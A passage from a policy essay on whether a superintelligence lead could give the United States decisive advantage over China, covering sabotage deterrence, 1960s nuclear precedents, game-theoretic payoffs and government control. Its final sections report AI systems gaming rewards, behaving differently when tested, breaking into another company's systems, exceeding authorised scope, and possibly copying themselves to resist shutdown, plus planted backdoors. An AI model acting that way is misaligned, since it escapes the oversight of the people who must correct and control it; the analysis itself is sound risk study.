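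Rivals may find a lead hard to detect, because satellites can show them a data centre but not whether the computers inside are running a chatbot or an AI that is designing its successor. Delaney thinks China would probably learn a lot through espionage, since American laboratories are unlikely to keep its spies out. But knowing what a system can do now is easier than predicting what it will make possible in two years. Many influential people in China also doubt that today's kind of language model can lead to superintelligence, so they might misread what the spies found.

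A sudden breakthrough could leave a rival too little time to respond. If progress is slow, the rival has plenty of warning but also a better chance of catching up, so it has less reason to attack. Delaney thinks MAIM works best between these extremes, if the change takes months or years. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage disagree about whether speed would make a race safer. Kreps thinks the most dangerous time is a long period in which nobody knows how close the others are, so a faster and more open race might be more stable. Brundage replies that fast races encourage companies and governments to cut corners on safety.

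It is also unclear what should trigger an attack. Automated AI research develops gradually, whereas a nuclear strike is unmistakable, so the leader could add a little computing power each month without ever giving its rival a clear reason to act. Delaney answers that vague threats can still deter. Russia, for example, doesn't know exactly what would lead a NATO country to shoot down one of its aircraft, but it would probably be bolder if it knew that nothing would happen. A rival could also begin with minor sabotage as a warning and then negotiate.

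Finally, the leader might hide its computers or spread a training run across many sites. Advanced chips are still concentrated in a few large data centres, which makes sabotage fairly easy. Dispersing them would take time and money, and might let the rival catch up. But if better algorithms greatly reduced the number of chips needed, a project could become much harder to find.

Bombing data centres would be especially dangerous. China designed its intercontinental missiles to carry nuclear warheads, so American commanders who saw one coming couldn't safely assume that it was only meant for a data centre. The threat of retaliation in kind also may not deter a country that is already losing. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) says that such a country might gladly trade its rook for the other side's queen. If both countries lost all their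 data centres, the leader would lose more.

Delaney roughly estimates a 70 percent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If China did expect this, he thinks there is a 60 percent chance that its attacks would delay American AI by at least six months, and if they did, a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down. These estimates imply about a 25 percent chance that all three happen. They also imply about a 17 percent chance that China attacks effectively and the United States refuses to back down, which is probably the most dangerous outcome. These are one researcher's guesses, but even someone more optimistic about MAIM would have trouble treating it as a reliable barrier.

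### China's nuclear programme in 1963 and 1964

The United States faced a similar decision when China was building its first atomic bomb. In July 1963 President Kennedy told Averell Harriman, his negotiator in Moscow, to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action against it. Khrushchev wasn't interested. That September Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's president, visited Washington and suggested commando raids. Kennedy asked him whether it was possible to fly 300 to 500 men to the nuclear plant at Baotou.

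In April 1964 Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, advised against attacking China's nuclear facilities. He thought a Chinese bomb would change the balance of power too little to justify the risk. The United States also might not know where all the facilities were, and bombing them would probably delay China by only a few years. On 15 September President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers agreed that they would rather let China test a bomb than start an unprovoked attack. They would consider striking the facilities if the two countries were already at war for another reason. China tested its bomb on 16 October.

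In late August, American intelligence analysts had wrongly predicted that China would probably not test a bomb before the end of the year. They also expected its first bomb to use plutonium, which they thought came from Baotou. It used enriched uranium from a plant at Lanzhou that they didn't think was ready, so a successful raid on Baotou would not have stopped the test. An attacker that misunderstood which data centre or training method mattered could also strike the wrong target.

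In 1964 the United States had thousands of nuclear weapons and China had none, but the United States still chose not to attack. A Chinese attack on American data centres would be far riskier, so this case suggests that a preventive attack is unlikely. However, nobody in Washington thought that one bomb would let China disarm the United States. Chinese leaders would have much more reason to attack if they believed that superintelligence would let the United States disarm China.

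Later cases fit the same pattern. Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007, and in June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. None of the three countries had nuclear weapons. In 1969, when China had a few nuclear weapons, a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how Washington would react to an attack on China's nuclear facilities, but the Soviet Union never attacked them.

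### RAND's work on preventive attack

Burdette and Demelash (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They think a preventive war over AGI is unlikely in absolute terms, but that a country would be more likely to start one to preserve its monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting it. This makes sense, because a country that already has AGI knows more about what it can do and could use it in the attack. China's data centres might therefore be in more danger than American ones if the United States developed AGI first.

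In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller points out that fear alone doesn't start a war, because the attacker also has to decide that attacking is better than its alternatives. China might prefer to let the United States do the expensive research, then steal or copy the results and use them more effectively. In that case, bombing American laboratories would destroy something China wanted.

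Mueller describes three ways to discourage an attack. A country can protect its AI programme with defences, concealment and spare capacity. It can threaten to retaliate, although this works badly if the attacker expects to remain anonymous. Or it can reassure its rival, perhaps by sharing technology or leaving its own data centres vulnerable. Protection and reassurance conflict, since a country can't make the same data centre both well protected and easy to destroy. Mueller also advises the leader not to exaggerate what AGI could do in war. This would be hard, because AI companies have commercial reasons to exaggerate.

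Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend that the United States make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter an opponent's new AI-enabled weapons. The aim is to get through the transition to AGI safely, whoever reaches it first. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* also recommends resilience and mutual restraint over threats of preventive war. If such measures worked for both sides, each would have less reason to strike first, but the leader would also find it harder to turn its lead into dominance.

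### Whether both sides could hold back

Katzke and Futerman describe the race as a trust dilemma, in which each country would rather hold back as long as it believes the other will too. Their illustrative payoffs are:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | United States 10, China 10 | United States 0, China 2 |
| United States races | United States 2, China 0 | United States 1, China 1 |

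If p is the chance that China holds back, the United States can expect a payoff of 10p from holding back and 2p + (1 − p) from racing. Holding back is better if p is above one ninth, or about 11 percent. The threshold is this low because winning alone is assumed to be worth only 2. If winning were worth 9, the United States would need to be more than 50 percent confident that China would hold back. If winning were worth more than 10, the United States would do better by racing whatever China did, and the race would be a prisoner's dilemma. A study summarised by RAND suggests that this could happen.

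The two sides disagree mainly about how good it would be to win. Katzke and Futerman put the value of winning low because the winner might face a war, lose control of its AI or lose its democracy. Someone who thinks those problems are manageable would value winning more. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that shared dangers such as misaligned AI could create conditions for cooperation when they are added to a model of the race.

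Each side would also have to check that the other was keeping its promise. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, doubt that traditional arms control could work, because military and civilian AI are often the same. Inspectors would need access to a country's military and commercial secrets. Vaynman and Volpe are more convincing about today's models, which companies sell to everyone. A huge project that sold nothing would be easier to identify, but a company could train a dangerous system in the same data centre that runs its chatbot.

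### Who would control the system

Private companies own the most advanced American models. Before the president could use superintelligence against a rival, the government would have to buy access, persuade the company to help or take over the project. Aschenbrenner expects the government to take charge before superintelligence arrives. Mueller suggests that Chinese leaders might doubt Washington's ability to control an AGI built by a private laboratory. That doubt could make them less afraid of an American lead, although they might also worry about a company acting on its own.

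Taking over the project would create a different problem. Katzke and Futerman argue that a system able to defeat other countries' armies would also give the few people who controlled it power over everyone at home, making a coup much easier. Katzke and Futerman think the system would need to follow constitutional principles even when its operators told it not to, just as soldiers should refuse illegal orders. But a system that could refuse to help with a coup might also refuse to launch an unprovoked attack on China.

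Delaney mentions a more specific safeguard. The United States could train its AI never to help overthrow a foreign government, and to block any attempt to build a successor without that rule. If China could verify this, it would have less reason to sabotage the project. The United States might not agree, because it would be giving up one of the main things a decisive advantage might allow it to do.

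### Whether the leader would use its advantage

In an exercise described in RAND's *Infinite Potential*, participants imagined that China had reached AGI first. They wanted the American government to be able to find out quickly whether this gave China a lasting advantage. Those who thought the advantage was important took responses that could destabilise relations with China more seriously. The leader would also need to know whether its advantage would last, and much of that information would have to come from the AI whose reliability was in question.

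A rival could give the leader more reason to distrust its own AI without destroying anything. Delaney notes that China might plant hidden malicious code in an American model, or merely claim to have done so. Engineers could search for the code, but they would find it hard to prove that they had found all of it. A president who wasn't sure whether the model had been compromised would be unlikely to let it attack China's nuclear forces, even if the claim was false.

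Delaney also distinguishes a decisive advantage, with which the leader would almost certainly achieve its aims but possibly suffer considerable losses, from an overwhelming one, with which those losses would be negligible. A war with China could disrupt trade and take resources away from a rapidly growing economy, and a few Chinese warheads might still get through. The leader might prefer to keep getting richer in peace. This is more plausible if it felt safe, because a leader that expected China to catch up soon would be under more pressure to act.

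### Whether the system would stay under control

The strongest objection to using superintelligence as a weapon is that its owner might not be able to control it. Developers usually train AI by rewarding behaviour they want, but the system may learn to get the reward in a way they didn't intend. Rendall and colleagues point out that many different goals can produce the same good behaviour in training. Developers can see what the system does without knowing which goal is behind it, and it may act differently once it has real power. Tests are of limited help because today's leading models can often detect when they are being tested and sometimes change their behaviour.

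There is already some evidence that AI systems can behave unreliably. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Rendall and colleagues cite the incident as evidence that AI can knowingly break rules in pursuit of a reward. That September, Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. These failures don't prove that superintelligence would turn against its owners, but a military system could cause a disaster in a nuclear crisis just by exceeding its orders.

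According to Katzke and Futerman, the belief that superintelligence is decisive makes this problem worse in two ways. A system strong enough to defeat China's armed forces could probably defeat America's too, so the United States would have little protection if it lost control of the system. The very fast progress that could make a lead decisive would also leave little time for safety work. Rendall and colleagues add that shutting the system down may not work, since it could copy itself elsewhere or persuade people to leave it running.

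Experts disagree widely about how likely this is. In a 2023 survey cited by Rendall and colleagues, 40 percent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that AI would seek power by 2043. Some problems might become easier if AI systems could help with safety research. But Rendall and colleagues point out that Aschenbrenner's plan to pause for this work assumes that China wouldn't attack in the meantime. They also doubt that the Trump administration would make safety a priority.

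A government might build superintelligence despite the danger. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, American leaders see a 10 percent chance that their own superintelligence would escape control and threaten humanity, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if they don't. They consider the two outcomes equally bad. If they care only about their country's survival, they should build it. If China reasoned the same way and each project had an independent 10 percent chance of escaping control, the chance that at least one did would be 19 percent.

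Before the first atomic test in 1945, scientists considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Hendrycks and colleagues report that the physicist Arthur Compton would accept a risk of no more than three in a million. The 10 percent risk in the example is more than 30,000 times higher. Barnett and Scher think aiming for one specific weapon may be much safer. But people would then have to do more of the work, and the leader would lose some of the speed that was supposed to make its advantage decisive.
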